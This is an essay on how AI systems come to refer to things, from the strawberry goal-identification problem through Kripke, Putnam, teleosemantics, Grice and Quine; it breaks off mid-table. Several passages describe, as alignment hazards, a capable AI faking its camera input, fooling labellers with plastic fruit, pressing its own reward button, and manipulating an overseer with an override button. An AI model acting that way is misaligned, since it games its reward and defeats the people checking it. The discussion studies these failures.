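# Reference and human-like concepts in AI systems

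## What it means for a learned system to refer

Reference is the relation between a word, thought or other internal state and the thing in the world that it is about, called the referent. The name "Paris" refers to a city in France, and so does a traveller's memory of Paris, though nothing in the traveller's head resembles a city. Philosophers long studied reference with human speakers in mind, but machine learning has made it an engineering problem too. Someone who wants an AI system to fetch, make or protect a certain thing must get the system to pick out that thing, and for most things nobody can write a definition that a machine could apply. Designers instead train the system on examples, ratings or instructions until its outputs fit them. It can then be hard to tell what the system has learned to pick out.

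### The strawberry and its rivals

Suppose that people label pictures as "strawberry" or "not a strawberry", and that a system trains on the pictures until it reproduces the labels almost without error. It may have learned the concept "strawberry", or it may have learned "red thing of this shape" or "thing the labellers would call a strawberry". The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. In *Goal-concept identification* (2016), he asked how to convey to a very capable AI a goal like "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". He chose a humble goal and left out side effects, the rest of human values and any philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean, to isolate the problem of getting a fairly clear idea across.

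The fruit is the *intended referent*, the thing the designers mean. The *specification* is whatever they supply to single it out. Here it consists of labelled pictures, but in other cases it may be words, rewards or a feature they have located inside the system. The *labelling process* produces the labels and includes the people, their eyesight and habits, the camera and the button they press. This process is distinct from the property the designers want the labels to mark.

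A *concept* is whatever in a mind or model separates the cases that fall under it from those that do not, and supports inferences about them. Someone with the concept "strawberry" can tell strawberries from cherries and infer that a strawberry grew on a plant and will rot. The *extension* of a concept is all the cases it applies to, including those nobody has met yet. The *training distribution* is the much narrower range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training pictures come. The three candidate concepts have different extensions, as a few cases show.

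| Case | Strawberry | Red thing of this shape | Thing the labellers would call a strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe strawberry | yes | yes | yes |
| Banana | no | no | no |
| Unripe, pale green strawberry | yes | no | yes |
| Plastic strawberry that the labellers see through | no | yes | no |
| Plastic strawberry that deceives the labellers | no | yes | yes |

If the training pictures show only ripe strawberries and things like bananas, all three concepts earn the same perfect score.

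A system that plans its actions, rather than only sorting pictures, also needs a *world model*, the part that predicts what it will observe and what its actions will do. Its camera gives it only pixels. Yudkowsky (2016) explained in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* that a teacher who holds up a strawberry wants to convey that a nearby cause of the pixels is a strawberry. A system that took the lesson to be about the pixels could reach its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its own webcam. So "strawberry" has to be a *latent variable*, a quantity that the world model infers but never observes directly. Such variables are useful because they make a model simpler. For example, one hidden fact, that there is a strawberry on the table, explains why the redness, the seeds on the outside and the sweet smell occur together.

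A world model's *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and latent variables it uses to describe the world. A cook's ontology includes strawberries, but a physicist's model might contain only quantum fields, and someone must then work out which pattern in the fields is a strawberry. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies a small version of this task, which is to locate small moving patterns in a simple grid simulation. ARC holds that the same method would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory. The task becomes harder if the ontology changes during the system's life. *Ontology identification*, an article in the same line of work as Yudkowsky's, discusses how to give a goal to an advanced agent whose way of representing the world is likely to change in ways its developers did not foresee.

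### Content, selection and control

"Does the system refer to strawberries?" contains at least three questions, though people often treat it as one. The question of content is whether the system has an internal state that is about strawberries. The question of selection is whether the specification singles out that state rather than another candidate. The question of control is whether that state governs what the system does.

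The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defines representations as internal entities that stand for other entities in the world. This definition does not require consciousness, and it is broad enough that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. He sorts most theories of what a state represents by two principles. On the information principle, a state represents strawberries if it correlates with strawberries under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. On the use principle, it represents strawberries if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at strawberries. Few philosophers think that either principle is enough alone. What makes a state represent one thing and not another is still disputed, so *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) leaves the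 question open and addresses only how a system's representations are organised once someone has assigned them an interpretation.

Researchers can apply both principles to a real network. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell which tiles lay on which squares. The probes succeeded, which is evidence that the activity carries information about the board. When the researchers altered the activity to match a white tile on a square that held a black one, the network made moves that suited a white tile, which is evidence that it uses this information. Together, these results make a fair case that the network represents the board.

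A match between internal states and outside facts can still mislead, because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, different models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input. For example, a probe that detects strawberries perfectly in the training pictures also perfectly detects red things of that shape in those pictures. Altering the state the probe reads may change how the system treats plastic strawberries as much as how it treats real ones. To determine which property the state is about, a researcher has to test cases where one property is present without the other.

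Even if the answer to the question of content is clearly yes, selection can still fail. The fullest example is in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* on Arbital, the site of explanatory articles where Yudkowsky worked it out. A presenter puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a labeller presses a button when she sees something on the pedestal that looks like a strawberry. The AI is capable, and its rich world model includes strawberries, strawberry farms, the labeller's beliefs and the mechanics of the button. The labels are the last link in a chain that runs from the farm to the fruit, the pedestal, the labeller's eyes, her judgement and her finger. The designers want to point at the fruit, but their labels fit "objects that come from strawberry farms", "objects that make the labeller think of strawberries" and "whatever gets the button pressed" about as well.

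A single slip can even favour the wrong concept. If the labeller accidentally hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, no fact about strawberries explains that label, but a concept based on the button does. Charlie Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, made the same point about examples in general, saying that the description that fits them best is "the things the humans would give as examples".

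The answer can be yes on selection and no on control. Suppose the designers fix their labels by cutting every object open first, so that real strawberries get a "yes" and plastic ones get a "no". The system learns to tell real strawberries from excellent fakes. The designers then build this classifier into a delivery robot and separately train the robot's choice of actions on customers' ratings at the door. The robot identifies a plastic strawberry as plastic but delivers it anyway, because it was trained to act in ways that get high ratings and the plastic one looks better in photographs. The specification correctly picked out the strawberry state, which is present in the robot but does not control its actions.

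This case is an example of a general distinction Chalmers draws between an AI system believing that a dangerous outcome has occurred and having that outcome as a goal. Both involve the same concepts, so knowing that a concept is active isn't enough to establish whether the system is pursuing the thing, avoiding it or merely keeping track of it.

The question of control may also have no clear answer. In the discussion beneath *identify goal concept*, a fuller copy of Yudkowsky's article on the strawberry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that it is hard to think clearly about such problems before saying what a goal and a concept are. Yudkowsky replied that a concept classifies states of the world into positive and negative instances, and that a goal concept describes the set of worlds towards which an agent is trying to steer. He granted that a separable goal is more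 elusive in a neural network trained by reinforcement, where rewards shape behaviour directly. Such a network may have many states that each influence behaviour slightly, rather than a single strawberry state that either steers it or doesn't. Christiano seems right at least that claims about what a system is "really" after need some account of how that system chooses.

Even if the labels fit three concepts equally well, the system may still learn the one its designers intended. Something other than the labels, such as the structure of the system or the order in which it learned things, would then determine the concept, and it may happen to favour the fruit. In that case the designers would have the system they wanted, but they would have no evidence of this.

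### Words and goals

Language models use the word "strawberry" fluently, but whether their words refer at all is disputed. Sceptics hold that a system trained only on text lacks the needed tie to the world. Externalists, who think that outside connections help to fix what a word refers to, reply that a model can inherit reference from the people who wrote the text, since they have such ties, much as a schoolchild can refer to Napoleon without having met him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that this answer does not yet explain what internal organisation would let inherited reference guide the model's behaviour.

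A system's words can refer correctly whatever its goals are. If a delivery robot says "Here is your strawberry" while handing over a plastic one, its sentence is false because "strawberry" refers to the fruit. Verbal deception depends on words referring correctly.

A fruit-picking machine with no language could have a goal about strawberries, and a system that prints English could mean something different by it than we do. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever point out that when a credit-rating system prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument about what gives its outputs their meaning to establish that it means Lucie is high risk. They apply the point to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Building exactly that rule into a system requires the system to have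 the concepts of injury and harm. If its concepts differ from ours, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one that is suitably related to harm, such as one whose content depends on facts about human flourishing. For a system to follow an instruction in words, then, the words must pick out within the system what they pick out for the speaker, and the system must act on what they pick out.

### Why the difference matters for value specification

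A system that only labels pictures will occasionally mislabel a good fake if it has learned "thing the labellers would call a strawberry" instead of "strawberry". The mistake matters more in an optimiser, a system that searches through possible actions for those that score highest by some criterion, because its search will favour fakes wherever they are easier to produce than the real thing. Arbital gives the examples of an AI making a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the labeller, or building a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it. A second human with an override button would not solve the problem, since a capable enough system could model and manipulate that person too.

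Testing gives limited protection. If the system presents its plastic strawberry to learn whether it counts, the labeller presses the button, which means yes. The problem may also take a long time to appear. A system that understands fruit but not the labeller's psychology cannot exploit the difference between the intended concept and its rival, so it behaves well throughout development. The rival concept starts to matter only once the system understands people.

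The reasoning about fruit also applies to *value specification*, the attempt to give an AI system goals that match what people care about. Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem* is a commentary on a post by John Wentworth about values that depend on latent variables in a person's own world model. It assumes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for the measure. Demski holds a strong version of the law, in which an approximate statement of what people value is almost never good enough to optimise.

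The risk from learning the wrong concept depends on how hard the system optimises and what options it has. A robot that can only fetch fruit from one supermarket will bring strawberries whichever of the concepts it has learned. Arbital lists a similar remedy called conservatism, which restricts the system to plans that closely resemble approved ones, down to the same brand of strawberry from the same shop. This makes the system safer but gives up most of what a capable system could do.

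Yudkowsky described a more satisfying demonstration, in which the system would have a causal model of its surroundings and could form concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data. It could fake its own camera input or make counterfeit objects, but it would still pursue the real object. He called this the "toy" version of the problem and said it was still pretty difficult.

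## What fixes reference: description, causal history, function and intention

When a designer holds up a strawberry to teach a system, something must determine that the lesson is about strawberries. Philosophers have long asked what makes words and thoughts refer to particular things. Most of their answers appeal to the description a speaker has in mind, the history of the word, the function a mental state evolved to perform, or what the speaker meant the hearer to understand. These accounts compete as theories of human language and thought, but a designer can also read them as advice about what to put into a specification.

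### Fitting a description

On the descriptive account, a word refers to whatever fits the description that its user associates with it. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, attributes the strict version to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, for whom a name is short for a description. "Aristotle" might then mean "the greatest man who studied with Plato". Later philosophers replaced the single description with a cluster, because people are often wrong about one detail or another. Kripke sets out the cluster version as a vote. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the properties that a speaker believes X to have, and give each a weight wᵢ for its importance. Write φᵢ(y) = 1 if the object y has the property and 0 if it lacks it. Then y is the referent of "X" if it is the only object for which

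Σ wᵢ φᵢ(y) > ½ Σ wᵢ.

If no single object wins the vote, the name refers to nothing.

The description theory works well for the name "Neptune". Astronomers inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of other planets. If Urbain Le Verrier named it before anyone had seen it, he could identify it only by a description, "the planet that causes these disturbances", and the name referred to whatever fitted that description.

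Most names do not work like that. Kripke's best-known argument for this uses a story about the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only one thing about Gödel, that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with it. Schmidt would then fit the description that people associate with "Gödel". If the descriptive account were right, these people would have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks they have clearly been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

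Similar cases occur with real names. Many people credit Giuseppe Peano with axioms for the natural numbers that Richard Dedekind reportedly found first, yet "Peano" does not refer to Dedekind. Other speakers know too little about the person they are naming to single him out. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman.

Defenders of the account can change the description so that "Gödel" means the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem. Kripke answers that this is circular, because people can attribute a theorem to Gödel only if they can already refer to him. P. F. Strawson let a speaker borrow another person's reference, as in "the man Jones calls Cicero", but people forget or misremember where they heard a name. A speaker might have learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator but wrongly recall learning it from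 Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The speaker is still talking about the orator.

Some descriptivists go further and put the word's whole causal history into the description. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) calls them "causal descriptivists". Their position is hard to refute because, as Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke, any theory that explains in independent terms when an object is the referent of a name also supplies a description that only the referent fits. But such a description contains little that ordinary speakers believe about Gödel, and it picks out the referent entirely through the causal history.

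A designer who followed the descriptive account would give the system a list of properties: red, sweet, about this size, seeds on the outside. A good plastic strawberry has most of the listed properties that a camera can detect. The designer could give more weight to a deeper property, such as having grown on a strawberry plant, but then the system must already have the concept of a strawberry plant. People use names in a similarly circular way when they identify Einstein as the discoverer of relativity and relativity as Einstein's theory.

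Kripke also distinguishes using a description to fix what a term refers to from using it to give the term's meaning, and the difference matters for any system that plans. Suppose people use the description "the length of this stick" to fix which length "one metre" refers to. The description isn't what "one metre" means, since they can sensibly say that the stick would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. Now suppose a designer describes strawberries as "the fruit in the boxes marked *strawberry* in this shop". If the description only fixes the referent, it picks out the kind of fruit now in the boxes, and that fruit remains the target in every future the system considers. But if the description is itself the goal, the system can satisfy it by putting plums in the boxes.

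### The history of a word

Kripke's alternative starts from how people pick up names. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker in a chain. Someone far along the chain still refers to that person, even if everything she believes about him is false and she has forgotten who told her. But she must intend to use the name for the same person as the people she heard it from did. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is then referring to the aardvark, even though his use of the name traces back causally to the emperor.

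A causal chain is not enough to fix reference. A chain may run from the name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to him. A name's reference can also change even when everyone means to preserve it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but travellers misunderstood it and applied it to the island. Gareth Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. Michael Devitt kept the causal chain but allowed later encounters with an object to anchor the name again. Yang (2017) prefers Devitt's reply in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*. Kripke claimed only to offer "a better picture" than the descriptive one, not necessary and sufficient conditions for reference.

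Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water" and "gold" in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He challenged a pair of assumptions: that knowing a word's meaning is being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a word with the same extension.

To show that this is false, Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and seas hold a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart, so an Earth speaker and his double could have had the same thoughts, feelings and beliefs about what each called "water". Yet the Earth speaker's word applied to H₂O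 and his double's to XYZ. If a traveller had brought a glass of XYZ to Earth, people would have mistakenly called it water, and nobody could have proved them wrong for decades.

The Twin Earth argument rests on a judgement about an imaginary case. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes this judgement as the standard intuition among philosophers of language. The judgement has been persuasive. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025). Externalism also has support that doesn't depend on Twin Earth. Medieval scholars were badly wrong about magnets, and they could not have been wrong about magnets without referring to them.

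Putnam explained how the meaning of "water" depends partly on the liquid itself. A person who defines the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water" implies that other things are water if they are the same liquid as what is in the glass. Discovering what makes two samples the same liquid may take any amount of research. The speaker also assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people have called water before. If it turns out to contain gin, the speaker withdraws the definition.

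This is a better model of teaching than a checklist. A designer who followed it would present strawberries as samples and ask for more of the same kind of thing. The system would have to find out what underlying properties the samples share. Plastic fruit would not count, however red it was. Mistakenly labeling a scarf a strawberry would do little harm, because the system would set it aside as an outlier.

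Other people also help to fix what a word refers to. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one was the same as his concept of the other. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on speakers who could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. On this view, if a plastic strawberry fools the labeller, her "yes" is a mistake by the meaning of the word she was using, and a botanist could correct it. A specification built on this idea would include access to experts and a rule that their findings can overturn the labels.

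### One sample, many kinds

Asking for "more of the same kind" assumes that a sample belongs to one relevant kind. Kim Sterelny raised this difficulty in 1983, and he and Devitt later illustrated it with an echidna. A person who points at an echidna to name its kind is also pointing at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", because the question is what makes the act name the animal as an echidna and not as a mammal. Jaakko Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, notes that the difficulty extends to properties and parts. "Tiger" could have attached to the stripes, and "the Moon" could have attached to the one side that the people who named it had seen.

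Devitt and Sterelny answered with a compromise. The namer must have some description in mind, such as "that animal species", which rules out the stripes and the class of mammals. Causal contact then determines which species is named. The compromise brings back some of the trouble with descriptions. If cats turned out to be demons planted by a magician, Kripke would say that cats are not animals, but a namer who had meant "that animal species" would have to say that there are no cats. The compromise also leads to a regress, since "animal species" must have got its reference somehow. Reinikainen adds that children learn "dog" before "animal", which would be strange if naming dogs required the concept of an animal.

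Max Deutsch has argued that the qua problem is an illusion. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, it does so because it is hot, not because it is acidic, and nobody finds this mysterious. Similarly, he holds, an elephant causes a traveller to say "I dub this an elephant" because it is an elephant, not because it is loud. Sara Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, states the test this argument relies on. A property of a cause is relevant to an effect if the effect would not have occurred had the cause lacked that property. Cold acid would not have broken the beaker, so the heat is relevant.

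Too many properties pass this test. The beaker would also have survived if its glass had been thicker. This is harmless when explaining why a beaker broke, because breakages can have many causes, but a word with a definite meaning needs exactly one. The events between the elephant and the utterance also pass the test, as do the traveller's own intentions. Papic observes that when people pick out one factor as "the cause" of a house fire and treat the oxygen in the room as background, their choice depends on their interests. Her objection seems decisive against using causal relevance alone.

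Reinikainen looks for something more selective and finds it in "super-explanatory" properties. He takes the term from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau, and it refers to properties that explain many of a thing's other properties and why those occur together. Water's molecular structure explains its boiling point, its freezing point and its power as a solvent. A cat's genes and ancestry explain its whiskers and its hunting, but its whiskers do not explain why it is a cat, and being a mammal explains too few of its other properties. So "cat" attaches to the property that explains the rest, and the namer needs no description in mind. Reinikainen claims this for familiar kinds such as gold and kangaroos, but not generally for theoretical words like "electron".

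The same reasoning seems to favour even narrower kinds. The genes of a particular strawberry variety explain a berry's shape and flavour in more detail than its species does. A teacher can avoid this problem by using berries of several varieties, so that the species is the narrowest kind that explains them all. The labelling process is harder to rule out as the referent, because the labeller's judgement and finger movements explain the labels, including the mistaken ones, whereas the species explains the features of the fruit. A super-explanatory property therefore determines a unique referent only after someone has settled what needs explaining.

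Putnam also allowed that what counts as "the same" can vary with the speaker's purpose. Someone who asks "did you see the lemon?" may mean a plastic lemon, for example. A designer who supplies samples therefore has to indicate the purpose as well.

### What a state has the job of tracking

The accounts so far mainly concern words, but a frog's brain plausibly represents flies without using any. One view is that a brain state represents whatever reliably causes it, or whatever it correlates with. The standard objection is that this doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong, since a correlation only holds or fails to hold. A contributor to *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* points out that a brain can also represent Santa Claus, who has never caused anything in it.

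Jerry Fodor turned this complaint into what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in the frog, and a small dark pellet flicked past its eyes causes it too. We want to say that the state means "fly" and that the frog is mistaken about the pellet. But if the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or pellet", and the frog is right.

Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander each looked for the missing standard in biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says most theories of this type identify a thing's function with what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. On this view, the frog's state means "fly" because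 the mechanism that produces it was selected for catching flies, and the mechanism malfunctions when a pellet sets it off.

Fodor replied that natural selection does not settle the matter. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were generally flies, so a mechanism for catching flies and a mechanism for snapping at small dark moving things would have succeeded equally well. Defenders of the approach disagree about what the frog's state represents. Millikan looks at the parts of the animal that use the state. The frog's tongue and stomach do their job only when the thing caught is food, so she takes the state to mean something like "frog food". Neander looks at the part that produces the state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, so she takes the state to be about small, dark, moving things. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen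 it correctly. Millikan and Neander use the same evolutionary history, so that history alone does not fix the content.

Papineau's and others' versions face another hard case, about whether history matters at all. Swampman is an exact copy of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. He has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so on these versions his states lack the required functions, and what seem to be his thoughts about flies are about nothing. Papineau replies that his theory, like the discovery that water is H₂O, concerns the actual world, so imaginary exceptions do not count against it.

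Abram Demski applies this approach to machines. He holds that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect, and he does not require the optimising to be biological. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a language model's purposes back through the processes that produced it. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, optimised the model, a human optimised the gradient-descent algorithm, and evolution optimised the human. Demski also distinguishes historical optimisation, where some process actually selected the thing, from structural optimisation, where supposing that the thing serves a purpose explains its structure well. Swampman's thoughts qualify only in the structural sense. So would an accidental "1+1=2" spelled out briefly by drifting gas particles, which makes the structural reading less attractive. Demski treats the choice between the two readings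 as depending on what the theory is for.

Gradient descent strengthened whatever internal activity brought the strawberry classifier's outputs closer to its labels. If the training pictures included no fakes, that activity correlated equally well with strawberries and with pictures labelled "yes". The historical reading may then leave open whether the activity's function is to track strawberries or to track pictures labelled "yes".

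Neander's method would suggest that the state represents a visual pattern, rather than fruit or rewarded pictures, since a visual pattern is what the network can respond to. On Millikan's method, the answer depends on who or what uses the state. If the user is the network's final layer, it succeeds whenever its output matches the label, which suggests that the state represents rewarded pictures. If the user is a grocer who relies on the output, the grocer succeeds only when the fruit is real, which suggests fruit. A comment beneath *Teleosemantics & Swampman* raises the general problem that several users may explain the same process, though a theory based on history at least limits them to users that played a part in the selection.

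In one respect, the network's history supports the reading "strawberry" less well than the frog's history supports "fly". A fly nourished the frog and a pellet would not have, whatever any observer thought. The network's reward depended on the labeller's opinion, so a plastic berry that deceived her counted as a success. The training alone therefore supports "rewarded picture" better than "strawberry". The support for "strawberry" comes from the purposes of the people who set up the training.

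Demski discusses a similar conflict between purposes. If he called a hose a "wire", it would be correct to say both that he meant a hose and that "wire" does not mean hose, because his own effort and his society's effort to keep the meanings of words in order conflict. Similarly, a network's "yes" can mean "strawberry" to its designers while the internal state that produces it has the function of predicting labels.

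Even if the state's function is to track strawberries, this helps the designer less than it seems to. Accepting a plastic strawberry would then count as a malfunction, but the network would still accept it. To prevent this, the designer has to change what training selects for. Someone who wanted frogs that ignore pellets would fill the pond with pellets and let the frogs that ate them go hungry. Similarly, the designer can train the network on convincing fakes and make the reward depend on whether the fruit turns out to be real when cut open.

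### What the speaker meant

Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) proposes, roughly, that a person means something by an act if she intends it to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Grice compared two ways of informing Mr X that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X: showing him a photograph and drawing him a picture. The photograph would convince Mr X even if he had found it lying in the street, but he would learn nothing from the drawing unless he realised that someone was trying to tell him something.

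An ordinary classifier treats labels as Mr X treats the photograph: as data, looking for whatever correlates with them. A learner of the kind Grice's account suggests would treat them like the drawing and try to infer what the labeller meant to convey. By attending to her intention, it would correctly conclude that her hand had slipped if she labelled a scarf "yes", and that she wanted real strawberries but hadn't noticed the fake if she labelled a plastic one "yes".

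The Gödel case is an objection to the account as a theory of what words refer to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about Peano is a false sentence crediting him with Gödel's theorem. In one sense Luke intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved the theorem, but his word still refers to Peano. They conclude that an intention this rich is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. On Kripke's causal-chain view, a speaker needs only the thinner intention to use the name as other people use it.

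The usual reply is to distinguish what a speaker refers to from what her word refers to. In Kripke's example, a man sees Jones at a distance, mistakes him for Smith and says that Smith is raking the leaves. In a sense he refers to Jones, but "Smith" is still a name for Smith. The hearer still has to decide which reference to follow, because the speaker intends to talk about both the man he sees and Smith, and these intentions conflict. A labeller who says "yes" to a wax strawberry in poor light is in the same position. Kripke remarks that such a speaker will withdraw the statement once he knows the facts, which suggests a test. Along with the labels, a designer can supply evidence of which ones the labeller would withdraw if she knew more.

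Grice's account explains the reference of words by the reference of thoughts, but it does little to explain what makes a thought, such as an intention about strawberries, refer to them. That needs some other explanation, perhaps in terms of history or function. The gap is less serious for the human designer, who can have intentions about strawberries without a theory of how she does it. But the system must represent her intention correctly, and for that it needs a state of its own that is about strawberries.

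### Is there a recipe for the listener?

Steiner, writing about how to teach an AI values by example, searched the philosophical literature for a method the AI should use to learn what people refer to. He complained that philosophers treat reference as a property of sentences. For example, they ask how a remark about Vanya Ivanova can be about one particular woman when several people have that name. He wanted a functional account of how a listener interprets such a remark. He found work in Grice's tradition promising but too imprecise to build anything from.

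Neither Kripke nor Putnam gave a procedure for finding out what a word refers to, and the complaint is fair to that extent. They asked what a word refers to, and that question can have an answer that no listener is able to discover. For example, nobody in 1750 could have established that XYZ was not water. Their answers still help a designer, because they define what would count as a mistake. The puzzle about Vanya Ivanova is also closer to Steiner's own problem than he allowed. He worried that many hypotheses fit a set of examples about equally well, and the philosophers he found unhelpful stated that worry clearly as the qua problem.

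As for precision, he would have done better to look in psychology. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's picture of the listener into a calculation. Imagine a table with a strawberry, a red apple and a green apple on it, and a speaker who may say one word: "red", "green", "strawberry" or "apple". She says "red". A literal-minded listener gives the strawberry and the red apple a probability of ½ each. A better listener considers what else she could have said. Suppose that she chooses each word in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would then give to the thing she means. If she means the strawberry, the word "strawberry" scores 1 and "red" scores ½, so she says "red" one time in three. If she means the red apple, "red" and "apple" score ½ each, so she says "red" half the time. With no other reason to expect either fruit, the listener compares ½ with ⅓ and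 concludes that

P(red apple | "red") = ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓) = 3/5.

A computer can follow this procedure for interpreting a reference. It requires a list of the things the speaker might mean, a list of the words she might have used, and agreement about which words fit which things. These are easy to write down for three pieces of fruit on a table. But a designer who teaches a capable system with labelled pictures cannot list everything in its world model that the labels might be about. It is also not obvious that more evidence would narrow such a list to one entry. W. V. Quine, David Lewis and, in his later work, Putnam all took up this doubt.

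## Why evidence and use leave rival referents open

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist learning the language of a people whom no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a villager says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine argues that her evidence does not show that "gavagai" applies to rabbits.

Quine held that a translator can go only on how people respond to what everyone can observe, such as when villagers say yes to the question "Gavagai?" But rabbits are present in exactly the same situations as undetached rabbit parts, rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), and parts of the "rabbit fusion" (the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world). The villagers would therefore say yes on the same occasions whichever of these the word applied to.

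Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to one of its parts and one of its stages. The linguist could try pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the villager says yes, "gavagai" seemingly can't mean "rabbit part", since an ear is not a foot. But that depends on how she translates the villagers' phrase for "is the same as". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answer fits "rabbit part" too. Quine concluded that she can keep any of the rival translations by adjusting how she translates identity, plurals and similar devices.

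In practice the linguist will choose "rabbit". The maxim behind her choice, in Quine's later account, is that a short expression probably refers to an enduring, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013). Quine denied that the maxim has any objective basis. The linguist is assuming that the villagers are enough like her to have a short word for rabbits but not for rabbit stages.

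The premise about evidence is the most open to doubt. Someone who thinks causal history or biological function fixes reference will say that Quine left out the relevant facts.

### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman's riddle is about prediction. He called a thing *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future date *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after *t*.

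"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. *Bleen*, the reverse of grue, covers blue things examined before *t* and green things not examined by then. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's solution was that people should prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions. This explains why people prefer "green", but a learner with a different past would not have the same reason to prefer it.

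Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, raised a similar doubt about what a person means by a word. In the version told by Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, someone has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "plus" she used to mean addition, and not the function *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

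If she had meant quus, the answer consistent with her past use would be 5. She can reply that she is applying the same function as before, but Kripke, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, points out that her finitely many past examples leave open which function that was. If she says that adding means counting two heaps together, the sceptic can ask what she meant by "counting". Her disposition to answer "125" does not settle the matter either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, which are answers that do not fit what they mean.

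Unlike Quine, Kripke's sceptic lets the speaker consult everything in her own mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein as a sceptical one. It replaces the search for a fact about the individual that makes her mean addition with the question of whether her answers agree with her community's.

Someone training a machine to add can test for quus by asking for 68 + 57. The answer 125 rules out quus, but not a function that departs from addition only above 1,000. Tests can eliminate any particular rival of this sort, though they always leave others that differ from addition only on untested questions. The translations "rabbit" and "rabbit part", by contrast, agree on every question, as long as the translator makes matching changes elsewhere.

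### Putnam's permutation, worked by hand

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argued that even getting the truth or falsity of every sentence right would not settle what the words refer to. He imagined an interpretation of English on which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" refers to cats, with every other predicate adjusted so that every true sentence stays true.

Suppose the world contains only a strawberry, a plum and a bowl. The strawberry is in the bowl, and the strawberry and the bowl are red. The language has the names "A", "B" and "C" and three predicates. Swapping the strawberry and the plum wherever they occur in one interpretation gives a rival interpretation.

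| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | the strawberry | the plum |
| "B" | the plum | the strawberry |
| "C" | the bowl | the bowl |
| "is a strawberry" | {strawberry} | {plum} |
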